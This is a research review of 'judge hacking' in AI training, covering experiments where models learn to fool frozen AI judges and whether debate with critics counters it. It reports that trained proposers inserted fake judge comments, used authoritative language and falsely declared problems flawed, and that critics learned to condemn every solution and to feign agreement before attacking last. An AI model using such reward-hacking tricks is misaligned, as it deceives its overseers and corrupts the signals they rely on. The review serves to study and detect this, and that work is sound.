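Answers that fool a judge can look ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using frozen judges that could not see the right answers. One judge accepted a solution in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

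The table gives results for the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Answers right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

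Training on verdicts did not clearly improve accuracy on new problems in any of the 12 pairings of a model with a judge. Rewarding the larger model for correct answers raised its accuracy on new problems by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the flat accuracy in the last row may be due to the model or the short training rather than the judge.

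Judges deteriorated quickly. The share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell by 30% after an average of 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start generally deteriorated less (a correlation of −0.69). Size did not predict deterioration well across model families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rejection rate eventually fell by 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

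A large lead over the model did not prevent a judge's rejection rate from falling quickly. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but its rejection rate halved after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. With so few pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of a judge's skill from the effect of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges supervising stronger models.

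Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when a model judged its own answers and learned from those verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The setup suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that it could mistakenly approve. The approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap is at most 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time.

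Even a panel of three judges from different model families unanimously approved 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou used unanimous approval as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, because the model learned to exploit errors that the judges shared.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's worked much better, reducing its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. In a separate test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the model earned a reward only if the two answers matched. The judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, even after training. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, and debate is meant for cases where the judge can't find the answer alone. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made the weakest judge slightly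 worse.

### Early training with an opponent

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provided the first evidence that training debaters to win could make the judge more accurate. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. It initially agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts.

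Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters trained. Training consultants produced no such gain, although they also became more convincing. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards.

Training also changed how the models argued. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than untrained debaters. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer than untrained consultants, though this figure was uncertain, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. The debaters' win rates under the original judge and under GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

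These debaters defended assigned answers, and the researchers measured whether the judge chose correctly. Developers who want to train models through debate also need to know whether the models' own answers improve.

### The 2026 mathematics experiment

Kenton and colleagues measured this in the most thorough test of debate training so far. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems with known answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon surpassed it.

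The model wrote a solution as proposer and a critique as critic, with private reasoning before each. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If r is the share of votes for the proposer, the rewards were:

proposer's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If the proposer won six of the eight votes, it got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. The researchers also penalized bad formatting and overly long critiques. They used the known answers to measure progress but not to train the debaters.

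Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers.

The two-point gain is small, and the experiment had only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

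The judge's stability matters more than the difference between the peaks. Its Matthews correlation coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. The researchers could find the 72.6% peak only because they had the answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would see the reward still rising and might continue training long after accuracy had begun to fall. With debate, accuracy fell much less when training continued past the peak, at least over the length of training tested.

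Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. With a critic, it stopped most of this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

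Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

The researchers also instructed some proposers to give wrong answers. After training, these models reached about the same peak accuracy as the others despite the instruction. This was a mild test, because an instruction to mislead is probably easier to train away than a learned tendency.

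### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words, to test a judge that relied more on the debaters. They then compared judging with no critique, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

The judge deteriorated fastest without a critique and slowest with a rebuttal. The proposer's accuracy was lowest without a critique and highest with a rebuttal, where it nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. The stronger judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary tests.

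The rebuttal helped even though the debate became more hostile. Proposers answered the critics' bluffs with capital letters, bold text and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. A proposer's reply may therefore be worth including during training, even when it adds little in debates between models that have not been trained to win.

### Critics that learn to win with bad objections

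The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution. Without the limit of 50 to 150 words on critiques, the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy also collapsed. The critic was more aggressive at 150 words than at lower limits, but accuracy stayed stable.

A critic's dishonesty matters less if the developer keeps only the proposer after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and they want proposers to learn to write solutions that survive such attacks. But a proposer learns little from attacks that succeed whether or not its solution is correct.

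In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 debaters on competition mathematics, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with this judge it ended up between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on true answers. However, the judge also began to reject more correct solutions. In four-turn debates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps.

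The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn debates, they first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers blamed the rules, which gave the critic no reward for honesty and always let it speak last. They suggested penalising critics for objections the proposer can show to be false, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

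The proposer's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Suppose a judge initially accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 10% after the critic becomes more aggressive. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the two acceptance rates became equal, training would no longer favour right solutions.

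Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters.

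This explanation is plausible but untested. The two teams' rules also differed, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit exploited their judge too. The Qwen results came from one run of each set-up, so chance may account for some of the difference. A fair test would change only the difficulty or the word limit.

Persuading the judge of the truth may be hard. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the known answers, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved slowly, possibly because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. A critic must classify solutions better than the judge to be useful, as Elasky and colleagues found, but it may still fail to persuade the judge.

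### Whether the critic needs training too

Training both sides is expensive and makes the process less stable. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection to test how much the critic's training adds. This method imitates some effects of training without changing the model. The model writes N answers, and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. They can also select the most damaging critiques, which lets them vary the selection pressure on each side separately.

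The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker Qwen model as the judge, on 28 programming, visual logic and formal proof questions. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On the logic puzzles, selection without a critic already raised accuracy by about 20 points. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three subjects (programming, logic and proofs). Rebuttals helped on the programming and logic questions but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

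The averages hide differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger selection of critiques helped because some critiques contained an input that made the faulty program fail. On another, even the strongest critiques contained no such input, and selecting them lowered accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Developers could therefore try several independent critiques before training a critic.

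Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in their preliminary experiments, where critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that best-of-N can select only from answers the model already gives, whereas a proposer in training can develop new ways around a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also switched off the debaters' reasoning and used a judge that answered with one word in the main experiment. Its results are a reason to include an untrained critic as a baseline, but they don't show that it would remain effective throughout training.

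### How public platforms shape their writers

People who write for public platforms also learn what earns attention, so the kinds of writing that audiences reward become more common, as they do in AI training. Stack Overflow's votes encourage code that visibly works, and X's limits on AI note writers discourage corrections that are likely to divide raters.

The comparison with public platforms is weak in two ways. A person who finds a successful trick has to repeat it by hand, and others have to notice and copy it, whereas a training update changes how the model answers every question. Platform audiences also change and can learn to recognise a trick, but a frozen judge remains vulnerable to it throughout training.

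The evidence from platforms is also less direct than that from the training experiments, which compare the same model before and after it learned from verdicts. If popular answers on a platform become more polished over the years, writers may have adapted, or the writers who stayed may be those who already wrote that way. The AI system that writes notes for X comes closest to connecting the two kinds of evidence, since it learned partly from human ratings. Checking the accuracy of its notes repeatedly as training continues would be a useful test of judge hacking with a large human audience.

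### Signs to watch for when true answers are unavailable

A rising reward may mean that the model is improving or that it is fooling the judge. Testing the model on new questions with the same judge does not show which. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from true answers did. This is probably because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill works only on some. Developers have the most reason to suspect that a model is fooling the judge if its reward keeps rising after experts stop seeing any improvement.

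A one-sided win rate can show that a player has found a weakness in the rules. A critic that wins nearly every debate may be facing bad solutions, or it may have learned to make the judge reject everything. The developer can tell which by running the critic on solutions known to be right. An even win rate does not rule out the problem, since both sides may be getting better at tricking the judge at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues played the current proposer against earlier and later critics, which at least shows whether either side is still changing.

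Growing length is a useful warning sign in critiques but a poor one in answers. In Wang's test with the smallest judge, wrong answers that fooled it were about as long as other answers (186 tokens versus 183). Zhou found that successful wrong answers became shorter with one model and longer with another. The length of the judge's own replies is also worth monitoring. In the mathematics experiment without a critic, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge's checks became more superficial.

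Spot checks provide the most direct evidence. Experts should judge a random sample of answers independently, and the developer should keep their verdicts out of training. Zhou's audit worked this way, with correct answers that neither the model nor the judge saw. A second AI judge is a weaker substitute because it may accept the same errors as the first. Disagreement between the two is a reason to investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that their verdict is right.

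The sample should include both accepted and rejected answers, since an aggressive critic may lead the judge to reject good answers. It should also include many hard questions, where wrong answers are common and tricking the judge produces the largest training update.

Small samples reliably show only large changes. If experts find that 10 of 100 accepted answers are wrong early in training and 25 of another 100 are wrong later, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 10 to 15 could easily be due to chance, and detecting it reliably would take about 700 checks each time. If experts can't check that many answers, the developer should pause training at the first large disagreement and read the debates behind it before rewarding any more verdicts.
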